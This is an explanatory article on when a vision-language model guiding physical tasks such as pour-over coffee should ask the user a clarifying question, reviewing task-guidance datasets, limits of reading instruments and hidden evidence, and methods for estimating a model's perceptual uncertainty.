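# When a vision-language model guiding a task should ask the user a question

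## What does it mean for an assistant that watches a task to ask a question?

In task guidance, a helper watches a person carry out a physical task, such as brewing coffee, assembling a stool or replacing a hard drive, and gives step-by-step help. The helper has traditionally been a human expert, but more recently researchers have tried using vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and produce text. The user wears a headset or smart glasses with a camera that records egocentric video, which shows roughly what the wearer sees, and the assistant speaks to the user during the task. According to *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the assistant has to interpret the user's actions and progress, respond to questions, give instructions, detect mistakes and offer help unprompted.

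An assistant that watches a task often lacks a fact it needs. It can guess, wait for better evidence, look again, or ask the user. A question can distract a user who is holding a kettle of hot water, and a wrong guess can spoil the task, so the assistant has to decide case by case whether to ask.

### A cup of pour-over coffee

In pour-over brewing, the user puts ground coffee in a paper filter, sets the filter in a cone over a mug and pours hot water through it. *Automated Situated Task Guidance with Foundation Models* (Gutierrez, 2024) gives an eight-step recipe. The user measures 12 ounces of cold water into a kettle, assembles the filter cone, places it in the dripper, grinds 25 grams of beans, checks that the water has boiled, wets the grounds with a little water, fills the filter, and lets the coffee drain into the mug. Brewing guides commonly add a water temperature of 195 to 205 °F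 (about 91 to 96 °C).

Suppose an assistant watches this through a head-worn camera. The video shows the kettle and any steam, the grinder, the grounds in the filter, and the hand that tilts the kettle. It does not show the temperature of the water, since water well below the range also steams, or the weight of the coffee, since 20 grams in a paper cone looks much like 25. The assistant can read the weight if the user stands the cone on a kitchen scale whose display faces the camera, and it can read the temperature if the kettle has a digital readout that the camera can see.

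The user often knows more than the assistant. They may remember switching the kettle off two minutes ago or have counted the scoops. The value of a question therefore depends on what the user knows. A user with no thermometer can only guess at "How hot is the water?", but they can probably answer "When did it boil?"

The camera can also miss what the user is looking straight at. For *SigmaCollab*, Bohus, Andrist and colleagues (2025) recorded 85 sessions in which an AI agent called SIGMA guided untrained people through tasks that included making coffee with a capsule machine. Participants wore Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset, whose colour camera points upward and often misses important parts of the workspace, so the researchers gave the model images from one of the headset's grayscale cameras, which captured the user's hands better. In the coffee example, a scale on the counter could be below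 the frame while the user reads it easily.

### The DARPA programme and the recordings of human guides

Pour-over coffee became a test case through Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance (PTG), a military research programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded from 2021 to help mechanics, medics and other personnel with unfamiliar physical work. DARPA's *PTG* summary describes an assistant that learns a task from checklists, illustrated manuals and training videos, sees and hears through head-mounted cameras and microphones, and responds with speech and with graphics in an augmented-reality headset. The agency wanted "mixed-initiative" dialogue, in which either the user or the assistant can start an exchange, which would allow the assistant to ask questions.

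MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated the prototypes, which came from teams at ten companies and universities. The first trials used three kitchen tasks: rolling and slicing tortilla pinwheels, brewing pour-over coffee, and microwaving a cake in a mug. For four weeks, the evaluators did steps wrong, sometimes only slightly, to see how each system would handle the error. They also tested the systems in difficult lighting. No system came out best, and none of the errors was caught by every system. The teams then moved on to military tasks such as applying a tourniquet and completing a helicopter's preflight checks. The trials mainly tested whether a system noticed the user's mistakes, which is a different skill from noticing a gap in its own evidence.

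DARPA also helped pay for one of the two datasets that much later work relies on. *Can Foundation Models Watch, Talk and Guide You Step by Step* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this dataset, Watch, Talk and Guide (WTaG), which contains nearly ten hours of video in 56 recordings. Seventeen college students made the same three recipes while one of three instructors, all members of the research team, guided them by voice. The instructor sat apart and watched through the student's headset camera. To provoke natural mistakes and conversation, the researchers gave the instructor a complete recipe and the student only an outline. They transcribed 4,233 utterances and labelled the recipe steps, the intent behind each utterance and the student's mistakes, including wrong measurements.

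*HoloAssist* (Wang, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) used a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Its 222 participants formed 350 instructor-performer pairs and recorded 166 hours of video across 20 tasks, from changing the battery of a small camera to assembling furniture and servicing a circuit breaker. The researchers briefed instructors in detail but told performers only roughly what to do. The headset recorded seven streams: colour video, depth, head position, hand position, eye gaze, sound and motion.

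In both datasets the human guide saw the task through the user's headset, so the guide had much the same blind spots as an AI assistant would have. That makes the recordings useful for studying questions, although the original labels were not designed for it. Bao and colleagues marked instructor utterances as instruction, question, answer, confirmation or other, but did not record what a question was for. Wang and colleagues had labels for correcting mistakes, answering, confirming and adding instructions, but none for an instructor's own question. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues relabeled the instructors' speech in 43 WTaG and 72 HoloAssist sessions using thirteen categories, including a separate one for questions to the user, and noted what information each question sought.

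Newer collections differ in who guides the user. In *Ego-EXTRA* (2025), human experts act as a wearable assistant and guide trainees while seeing what the trainees see. In the recordings by Bohus and colleagues, the guide is SIGMA, a working AI system. SIGMA reads out one instruction at a time, then uses a language model to sort the user's less obvious replies into four classes: questions, self-talk, readiness for the next step, and more complex requests to move around the recipe. None of these classes is for answers to questions that SIGMA has asked.

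### The choices open at each moment

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Assistant Dialogue Generation from Streaming Egocentric Videos*, give a formal statement of the assistant's problem. At each time step *t* the assistant produces an output *s*, which is either a message or the empty output ∅, meaning silence. Over a video of *T* frames, the aim is to find the outputs that maximise

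$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid v_{1:t},\, s_{1:t-1},\, k)$$

Here *v* is everything the assistant has seen and heard up to that point, including the user's words. The earlier *s* terms are the assistant's past outputs, and *k* is optional task knowledge such as the recipe. The assistant cannot use future frames, so it must decide about the water before it sees how the coffee turns out.

Silence is by far the most common output. At two frames a second, a ten-minute coffee session requires 1,200 decisions about whether to speak. The median WTaG recording lasts ten minutes and contains 31 instructor utterances, so a guide starts speaking at roughly one decision in forty. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model trained directly on such data tends to stay silent, because silence is nearly always the right prediction.

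Their formula separates speech from silence and treats every kind of speech alike. To study questions one has to divide the options further. While the user reaches for the kettle, the assistant can:

- stay silent and keep watching, in case the user picks up a thermometer;
- look again, by examining an earlier frame more closely or switching to another camera, which costs time and computation but none of the user's attention;
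- instruct, which includes warnings, reminders and corrections ("Let the water cool for a minute");
- answer, if the user has asked something;
- ask.

Anything the assistant says without being asked is an intervention, including questions and warnings. The assistant can also try one option after another, such as looking at the scale again and asking the user only if it still can't read it.

### Clarifying questions and what resembles them

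A clarifying question asks the user for information the assistant needs to guide them correctly. The assistant could also respond to the same doubt about the coffee with several other remarks, which differ in what it knows afterwards.

| Remark | Kind | What the assistant gains |
|---|---|---|
| "How long ago did the kettle boil?" | Clarifying question | A fact it lacked |
| "Is that 25 grams of coffee?" | Confirmation question | A yes or no on one belief |
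| "Could you look down at the scale?" | Request to move the camera | A better view, which it still has to read |
| "Remember, the water should be 195 to 205 °F." | Reminder | Nothing, unless the user replies |
| "I can't tell how hot the water is." | Abstention | Nothing, unless the user volunteers it |

A confirmation question is a narrow clarifying question that asks the user to check something the assistant already believes. A reminder leaves the check to the user. That may be enough for an experienced brewer, but the assistant goes on to the next step as uncertain as before. Abstention means declining to answer without requesting the missing information. It avoids a false statement but leaves the user to work out what would help.

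Zhao and colleagues distinguish questions to the user, such as "How many toothpicks do you have?", from what they call environmental repair, where the guide asks for a better picture or clearer sound, as in "Could you look down more?". No camera angle shows the temperature of water in a plain kettle, so asking the user to move the camera would waste their effort. With a digital scale, asking them to move the camera may be the better choice, since the assistant can then read the number itself and read it again if the user adds more coffee.

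A turn's grammar doesn't reliably show which of these categories it belongs to. "Can you check the temperature?" has the form of a question, but the user may just check, nod and start pouring. Zhao and colleagues label each turn by its role in the exchange, so the same words can get different labels in different places. They also allow that a user may give a spoken answer to an instruction to check something, in which case the instruction has functioned as a question.

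### Three sources of doubt

The first source is the visual evidence, which may be missing or misread. The temperature of the water isn't in the video, so even a model with better vision can't recover it. If the model reads a scale display as 25 when it shows 23, a second look or a stronger model can correct the error. Early systems misread a great deal. When Bao and colleagues used BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, to describe frames from their kitchen recordings, only about a quarter of the captions were truthful. Current VLMs read images far more accurately.

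Unclear intent is another source of uncertainty. A user who sets out a second mug may be planning to brew for two or just clearing a space, and the picture is the same in both cases. The user's preferences may also be unknown. If the scale shows 28 grams, the user may have made a mistake or may like strong coffee.

People also differ in how much guidance they want. Bao and colleagues had members of their team rate a language model's remarks for helpfulness and annoyance, with two ratings for each of 936 moments. Agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.14 for helpfulness and 0.02 for annoyance. The raters were judging recordings instead of cooking, so the figures are weak evidence of what real users would tolerate, but they suggest that no single standard of "too much talk" will suit everyone.

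Dialogue systems have long had to deal with uncertainty about the user's intent and preferences. Gutierrez describes earlier systems, for jobs such as hotel booking, that collected details from the user until they had enough to act. The main concern here is perception uncertainty, or doubt about the scene, because it arises from the assistant watching the task. These sources of uncertainty can still overlap. In the 28-gram example, the assistant needs to be fairly sure that it has read the scale correctly before asking whether the user wants strong coffee.

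### Over-asking and the missed question

An assistant can err by over-asking or by missing a question. It over-asks when the answer would not change its guidance or when the benefit of asking doesn't justify the interruption, such as asking about the temperature when the kettle's display clearly shows 200 °F. It misses a question when it guesses or stays silent although asking would have been better, for instance when the kettle has stood for ten minutes and the assistant tells the user to pour without asking about the temperature.

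Reducing one error tends to increase the other. If the assistant estimates how likely the water is to be outside the range and asks whenever the estimate passes a threshold, lowering the threshold catches more kettles that have gone cold but also produces more questions about kettles that are fine. Raising it does the reverse, so moving the threshold only trades one error for the other unless the estimates also improve.

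An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows the same trade-off for unprompted speech in general. Their agent decides whether to speak by weighing specific evidence, such as an observed error or a completed step. In a comparison version, a language model decided directly. On the WTaG sessions, this version made 14.83 unprompted remarks a minute, against 1.32 for the original. It scored higher for giving needed guidance correctly and on time (0.119 against 0.046, on a scale from 0 to 1), but a smaller share of its remarks were appropriate (2.0% against 7.2%). Results on HoloAssist followed the same pattern. The comparison exaggerates the downside of speaking up, because more than 60% of the talkative version's remarks repeated earlier ones, and a simple check for repetition might have removed many of them.

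Better judgement can reduce the trade-off. The same researchers tested the part of the agent that decides which of the user's remarks need a reply. The agent made 1.94 replies a minute on WTaG when it used their categories of user speech and 2.99 when it didn't, but its score for timely, correct replies was practically the same (0.209 with the categories, 0.210 without).

Both errors are harder to count than to define. Zhao and colleagues normally treat a guide's question as optional when it follows an apparently successful step, so some missed questions don't lower an assistant's score. Conversely, an assistant's precision falls when it asks a sensible question that the human guide happened not to ask. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a guide's silence in the recording does not prove that speaking would have been wrong.

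## What can a camera not tell the assistant?

An assistant can be unsure about a scene for three reasons, and asking the user is only sometimes the best response. The fact it needs may not show up in ordinary images, such as how hot a pan is or how much salt has already dissolved in a soup. The image may show the fact but the model may misread it, as can happen with a dial, a kitchen scale or a measuring cup. Or the fact may not be visible at that moment, because a hand blocks the view, the picture is blurred, the object is outside the frame or the event is already over.

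| Gap | Example | What to try first | When to ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the image | Temperature of water in a plain kettle | A thermometer, or the time since the kettle boiled | When the user remembers or can measure something the assistant can't |
| Present but misread | Needle on a dial thermometer | A closer crop, a stronger model or a digital instrument | When the number matters and the reading is still doubtful |
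| Temporarily hidden | Scale display behind the user's hand | Waiting, checking earlier frames or moving the camera | When the evidence is gone, or won't return before the next step |

A camera can capture some facts only at certain times. Salt is visible as it falls from the spoon but not once it dissolves. If the assistant recorded two spoonfuls going in, it doesn't need to ask about them later, but if the camera was pointed elsewhere, it can learn about them only from the user.

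### Heat, weight and doneness

An ordinary camera doesn't record the temperature of water, but its images can give clues. Water at a rolling boil is close to 212 °F at sea level, so an assistant that saw the kettle boil can estimate how far the water has cooled since. The estimate is rough, because the rate of cooling depends on the kettle's material, its lid and the amount of water.

A thermal camera does record heat, but it shows temperatures as colours, which the model has to interpret using a scale bar beside the picture. In *ThermEval* (2026), most recent models read the bar almost perfectly, but some smaller ones did not. InternVL 3 (8B) frequently dropped the decimal point, turning 33.5 into 335, and MiniCPM occasionally added 200 to the true value. A simple check for impossible temperatures would catch errors of that size.

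Quantities are difficult to estimate because a single image doesn't fix the size of what it shows. A small bowl near the camera and a large one further away can produce the same picture, so a model has to judge scale from objects whose usual size it knows. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, with 10,813 questions such as "How tall is this microwave?" that require an answer in centimetres. Errors in length grow when converted to volume, so an assistant that overestimates each dimension of a heap of flour by 10% overestimates its volume by 33% (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). Weight adds another unknown, because packed flour weighs more than the same volume of sifted flour.

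People are not very good at such judgements either. *FlowBench* (2026) included questions about whether objects lie within a given distance of each other. People answered 71.3% of them correctly, compared with 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 80.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, and judging distances is different from judging grams of coffee. Still, the result suggests that an assistant gains more by asking how many scoops the user put in than by asking for an estimate by eye.

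A camera can show some signs of doneness, such as browned onions or a nearly full cup, and models have become good at spotting them. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that this Google robotics model found the right moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average distance of 0.96 seconds. If water leaves the kettle at 8 grams a second, that is about 8 grams, which is tolerable in a mug of coffee. But a camera can't show whether the inside of a chicken breast is done, because the usual safety advice is a core temperature of 165 °F (74 °C), which the surface does not reveal.

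Sometimes "done" or "enough" also depends on the person. *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI tools for blind people gave inconsistent answers about whether a user had applied enough of a makeup product. A better camera wouldn't fix that, because the tools didn't know the user's standard.

### Reading instruments

Many facts that an image can't show directly become visible once the user puts a measuring instrument in view. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) introduced MeasureBench, the best-known test of whether VLMs can read such instruments. It has 2,442 image-question pairs, of which 1,272 use real photographs covering 26 types of instrument and 1,170 use computer-generated images. The instruments include thermometers, measuring cylinders, rulers, clocks and pressure gauges. A model's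 answer counts as correct if the number falls within an accepted interval, such as 64 ± 2 psi, and the unit is right.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 18 models, with 30.2% on the real images and 26.3% on the generated ones. Yet it named the correct unit for 96.2% of the real images, and most of the other models also exceeded 90% on units. The type of display made a large difference:

| Display (real images) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct |
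|---|---|
| Digital | 80.2% |
| Dial | 31.5% |
| Linear scale, such as a ruler or measuring cylinder | 21.9% |
| Several displays combined, such as a water meter | 3.8% |

A digital display only requires the model to recognise printed characters. On a dial or a measuring cylinder, the model has to find the needle or the liquid surface, work out the value of each mark and match the position to the scale. Lin and colleagues found that models usually followed this procedure but got a detail wrong, for instance placing an ammeter's needle one mark off and reporting 4.4 amperes instead of 4.5. Step-by-step instructions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 1.6 points. Longer reasoning before answering made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy.

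Training helped somewhat more. Reinforcement learning on 3,900 generated examples raised the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 10.9% to 35.2% on generated images, but only from 14.6% to 19.7% on real ones.

### Why the wrong number looks right

A model that recognises a measuring cylinder and gets its 100 mL capacity and unit right will give a plausible answer, such as "66 mL", even if it misreads the level. The user then has no reason to doubt the answer. If the model failed to recognise the cylinder, the user would probably notice the mistake.

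Mu and Zheng (2026), in *StateBind*, located the error more precisely. Reading a straight scale requires two things from the picture: the position *p* of the liquid surface or pointer, and the placement of the scale itself. If the zero mark would fall at position φ, neighbouring marks are δ_p pixels apart and each mark is worth δ_v, then the reading is

$$v = \delta_v \cdot \frac{p - \varphi}{\delta_p}$$

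A model can find the pointer perfectly and still get *v* wrong by misplacing the scale. Mu and Zheng asked two VLMs to give coordinates for both. Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo put the pointer or surface within one mark of the truth on 62.6% of the images, but the scale on only 24.4%, with a median scale error of 3.4 marks. On a thermometer with marks 2 °F apart, an error of that size would turn 200 °F, the right temperature for coffee, into a wrong one of about 193 or 207 °F. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a smaller gap, with 46.8% for the pointer or surface and 41.9% for the scale. Giving coordinates is a separate skill, so these figures may overstate the errors in ordinary answers.

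Their main experiment avoids that problem. They showed three VLMs a photograph and two candidate readings, such as 38.70 and 38.25 °C, and asked which was correct. The majority answer was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers drew the two candidates at their positions on the photographed scale, accuracy rose to 91.1%. Telling the models the unit, the direction of the scale and the value of each mark did not help. Extra reasoning did not close the gap either. In a further test on 45 images, models did better at low reasoning effort with the drawn candidates than at high effort without them.

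An assistant can't simply copy this trick, because the drawings relied on positions that people had marked by hand. An automatic version combined estimates from two VLMs and used another to check them. The answers it accepted were right 91.7% of the time, but it accepted an answer in fewer than one case in ten.

When the visual evidence is weak, a model's reading can reflect patterns learned from other data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers on MeasureBench clustered at multiples of ten, although the true readings did not. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10", the time clocks in advertisements usually show, for 73% of the real clock images. An assistant with a similar bias might report 20 or 30 grams of coffee when a mechanical scale shows 23.

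Models also predict their own weaknesses poorly. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), their forecasts identified the harder of two kinds of visual question in only 52% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Results from 2026

The MeasureBench scores describe models from 2025, and some newer models read instruments much better. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) added instrument reading to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, after the robot maker Boston Dynamics pointed to the need for it. An article from the data-labelling company Labellerr, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, gives success rates of 23% for the previous version, 67% for the general model Gemini 3.0 Flash and 86% for the new version. The new version's rate passed 90% when it could also zoom in and run code to estimate proportions. The next version, ER 2, followed in July. Google tested it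 on ten types of instrument, including liquid thermometers, rulers and digital displays, and Hansen and Xu report that it had the highest accuracy of the models compared.

Results were much worse on industrial photographs. For *InSituMeasure*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 2,922 tasks from real monitoring sites, where gauges may be dirty, reflective, partly covered or next to other gauges. The best of 24 models gave the correct value and unit in 25.7% of cases, even though the researchers counted the best of five runs. Units were again easier than values. When asked for the oil level in a gauge, some models instead copied nearby text, such as "STOP".

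The two sets of results come from different images and models, so they don't give a single current accuracy for reading instruments, but they do show how much the view matters. Shen and colleagues attributed 20.7% of the wrong values to the camera's angle alone, 18.3% to partial obstruction and 37.1% to several causes at once. A head-worn camera in a kitchen will produce many awkward angles, but the user can bring the thermometer closer, which isn't possible with a photograph.

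The strongest general models make perceptual mistakes on far simpler pictures too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. On one question, several models miscounted the coffee mugs in the foreground that had no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

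That share depends partly on how Kelly and colleagues built the test, because they kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once. Still, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern with different material, attributing 53% of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models to perception. The most common single fault was missing a decisive visual cue.

Small error rates add up over a task. If an assistant reads the scene correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 30 readings in a row right is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. Real errors are not independent, and many won't affect the guidance. But the assistant should still check important readings, such as whether the chicken is cooked.

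Asking the same model again is a weak check. In one example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), a person's head faces the camera while the eyes look to the left. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, each answered three times out of three that the person was looking toward the observer. Another model may not be an independent check either. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, on tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason.

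### Gauges that move

A cook often needs a reading that is changing, such as the temperature of milk as it heats or the weight of flour as it falls into a bowl. In *Lost in Motion* (April 2026), Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues tested whether models could follow such a reading. They used a testing machine to move the indicators of three instruments at controlled speeds: a circular dial, a straight scale and a vernier scale, which has two scales that slide past each other for finer measurements. They recorded 18 videos of each instrument, in which the indicator rose, fell, or rose and then fell while a digital clock in the picture showed the time.

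The researchers gave four models five frames a second and instructed them to locate the scale, compare successive frames and check that the readings made physical sense. To pass, a model needed an average error of no more than 5% and a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true readings. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed in only two settings, both with the straight scale, and GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash passed in none. In ten runs of one setting, Gemini 3 Flash averaged an error of 14.15% and a correlation of 0.61.

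The pass mark comes from industrial measurement, but it isn't too strict for a kitchen. On a thermometer that spans 200 °F, an average error of 5% of the scale is 10 °F, which is the full width of the temperature range for brewing coffee.

The errors followed two patterns. Some models repeated one value while the needle moved, and others held a value for several frames and then jumped. All four could read the clock in the picture almost perfectly, so they had not lost track of the time. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models take a few snapshots and repeat the last value in between. An assistant with this fault could announce that milk is at 140 °F several seconds after it passed that temperature. It would do better to take a fresh close-up just before the reading matters than to rely on a running estimate. The results for ER 2 suggest that newer models may track motion better, although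 finding the moment to stop pouring is a different test from reading a needle five times a second.

### Evidence out of sight

When something is hidden, nearby clues may still narrow the possibilities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, built a benchmark called ClueProbe to find out what video models do in this situation. They wrote 1,721 questions about 598 short clips, half of them egocentric, and sorted the questions by the evidence available:

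- 661 were answerable, because the video showed the answer;
- 429 were guessable, because a visible clue narrowed the answer to a few candidates;
- 631 were unanswerable, because nothing visible bore on the answer.

In one example where the answer can be guessed, a worker scrapes a patch of floor beside finished flooring. The video does not show what the worker will do next, but the finished part makes it fairly clear. The assistant should give its best guess and say that it is a guess. The researchers also recorded why each answer was missing from the video: the object was out of frame or covered, it was too small or blurred, or the event happened before or after the clip.

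When asked for a brief answer, each of the ten models gave a definite answer to at least 92.8% of the guessable questions, and none gave a correct, suitably hedged guess on more than 3.3% of them. On average, the models reached the answer the clue supported 76.8% of the time, but they presented it as something they had seen. Many also answered the unanswerable questions, which offered no clue. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 47.9% of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash 39.4%, while the eight open models declined between 2.9% and 26.5%.

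The models did better with an instruction that allowed them to answer, guess or decline. With this instruction, GPT-6.1 Terra guessed appropriately on 49.8% of the guessable questions and declined 78.0% of the unanswerable ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash declined more of the unanswerable questions, 86.2%, but it also declined 34.8% of the guessable ones. For most models, the instruction mainly made them decline more often.

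A small training experiment suggests that models can learn the distinction. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 546 new questions, 147 of them guessable. One version was trained to give hedged guesses to the guessable questions, and the other to refuse them. The first guessed appropriately on 40.4% of the guessable questions in the benchmark, up from 1.6%. The second refused 91.6% of them and also refused more questions whose answers were in the video than it had before.

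ClueProbe did not allow the models to ask questions, but its categories are useful for deciding what kind of question would help. If a bag of flour beside the bowl makes it likely that the user has already added flour, the assistant can check by asking, "Have you added the flour?" If nothing in view indicates how much went in, it needs to ask an open question. The assistant can also wait when a hand is over the scale, since the hand will probably move in a second or two, but waiting won't reveal what happened before the camera was on.

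A model's ability to detect missing information depends on why it is missing. Seven of the eight open models were least likely to decline to answer when the missing event lay outside the clip, perhaps because nothing in the picture looks wrong. The two commercial models had more trouble with objects that were too small or blurred. They were also better at detecting a blank video than a normal one that lacked the answer, so covering the lens is a poor test of whether an assistant can detect missing information.

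Skipped actions create a similar difficulty. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror, 2026) describes a system that checks cooking videos against the recipe as the task unfolds. A skipped step, such as failing to check the water temperature, doesn't appear in the video, and the user might still do it later. The system therefore finalizes its list of skipped steps only when the video ends, after the coffee is brewed. A live assistant can't wait that long, and the user may have checked the temperature while looking away from the kettle. Asking before the pour would settle whether the user checked it while there is still time to do so.

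### When a thermometer or scale replaces the question

A connected thermometer or scale sends its reading straight to the assistant, so the model doesn't have to find a needle or match it to a mark, and a hand blocking the display doesn't affect the reading. A continuous feed also avoids the stale readings that models gave for moving gauges. If no connected device is available, the next best choice is a digital one with its display in view, because models read digits much better than dials.

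A measuring device removes the need for a question only if it measures the quantity the recipe calls for, in the right place and at the right time. A probe that touches the pan instead of the middle of the chicken accurately measures the wrong temperature. An infrared thermometer measures only surface temperature, and it can read far too low on shiny metal. A scale weighs everything on it, so a reading of 25 grams may include the paper filter. The reading also drops when the user lifts the cone off to shake the grounds level, even though the amount of coffee hasn't changed.

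The camera can help check these conditions by showing where the probe sits and whether the cone was on the scale when the user pressed the zero button. If the assistant missed that moment, it should ask "Did you zero the scale with the filter on it?", because asking for the weight would only give it the number it already has.

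## How can a model tell that its perception is not good enough?

A model answers just as fluently when it misreads a thermometer as when it reads it correctly, so the assistant needs some other sign of doubt to decide whether to ask the user. Researchers have looked for that sign in the model's internal probabilities, its repeated answers, its stated confidence and a second look at the picture. Each method produces a score, which should match the model's accuracy and separate wrong answers from right ones.

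### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that readings it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the *N* answers:

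$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose an assistant reads kitchen scales 100 times:

| Average confidence | Readings | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The assistant's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.12. A lower ECE would not necessarily make it better at deciding when to ask. The assistant got 75 of 100 readings right, so if it gave every reading 75% confidence, its ECE would be 0, but it could not use those confidence scores to pick out the 25 wrong readings it should check with the user.

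A confidence score can only pick out wrong answers if it ranks them below right ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

ECE and AUROC can rank confidence scores in opposite orders. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on naming the dishes in food photographs. The confidence the model stated in words had an ECE of 0.011, better than the 0.053 for its internal probabilities. But the internal probabilities had an AUROC of 0.95, against only 0.56 for the stated confidence, which made them far more useful for deciding when to ask.

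### Answer probabilities and entropy

A VLM writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives a probability to every token it could write next. The simplest internal score is the average probability of the tokens it wrote. Another is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible answers:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Suppose the assistant asks its model whether a thermometer reads above 195 °F and allows "yes", "no" and "I don't know". Probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.11. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% give 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three answers.

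These scores take almost no extra computation, but they require access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. They also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on twelve open models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. At the low temperature that developers commonly use for answers, the probabilities were so concentrated that entropy was not very informative. Running the model a second time at a higher temperature, just to measure entropy, made the score much more informative.

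Entropy can't detect an error that the model makes with high confidence. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six pictures that three open models all got wrong with confidence above 0.99, for instance by denying that a visible object was there. A confidence threshold is also of little use when a model's confidence barely varies. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence stayed at about 0.999 on a standard set of visual questions.

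### Agreement between samples and frames

An assistant can also ask its model the same thing several times and see whether the answers agree. Simple matching would treat "200 °F" and "about 93 °C" as different answers, so a method called semantic entropy first groups answers by meaning. It then computes the entropy over the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_{k} \hat{p}(C_k)\log \hat{p}(C_k)$$

Here $\hat{p}(C_k)$ is the estimated probability of group *k*. For a commercial model that doesn't expose its probabilities, the share of answers in the group can serve as the estimate. If seven of ten answers give the water temperature as about 200 °F and three as about 190 °F, the semantic entropy is 0.61. If all ten agree, it is 0.

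Unanimous answers can still be wrong. When Seifi and colleagues sampled ten answers to each multiple-choice question, the answers fell into only 1.4 groups on average in one benchmark and 2.3 in another, so the method often had no disagreement to measure. It worked better on long answers. The method is also slow because it runs the model eleven times, once for the original answer and ten times for the samples.

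Comparing successive video frames is a way to repeat a reading with less extra computation, because the assistant examines the frames anyway. If it reads 23 grams in eight of ten frames and 28 in the other two, it can treat 23 as more likely to be correct. But neighbouring frames usually share the same angle and glare, so they tend to produce the same error. The models that Fu and colleagues tested on moving gauges sometimes repeated one value while the needle moved, which this check would count as perfect agreement. Disagreement between frames can also be misleading, because the true reading changes while the user is adding coffee.

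### Confidence stated in words

The easiest method, which can be used with any model, is to have the model state its confidence as a number. These numbers are often useless, though. In the comparison by Seifi and colleagues, 80.7% of the usable responses gave the maximum confidence whether or not the answer was right, and 9.6% of responses contained no usable number. Using larger models did not solve either problem.

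Newer models can have the same weakness. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) asked 15 leading language models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could know the answer to. It scored each stated confidence by its squared distance from the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating the true odds of being right. The results suggest that better general ability doesn't guarantee well-calibrated confidence, though the benchmark didn't test models on camera images.

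In the study by Seifi and colleagues, larger and newer models used the option to answer "UNKNOWN" more reliably, while small, older ones rarely used it.

### A second look

The assistant can also check an answer before relying on it. The P(true) method shows the model its own answer, has it choose between "True" and "False", and uses the probability of "True" as the score. Seifi and colleagues found that this was the only method that was clearly better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones in larger models. Its average AUROC rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest. That supports having a small, fast model watch the task and a larger one check the readings that matter.

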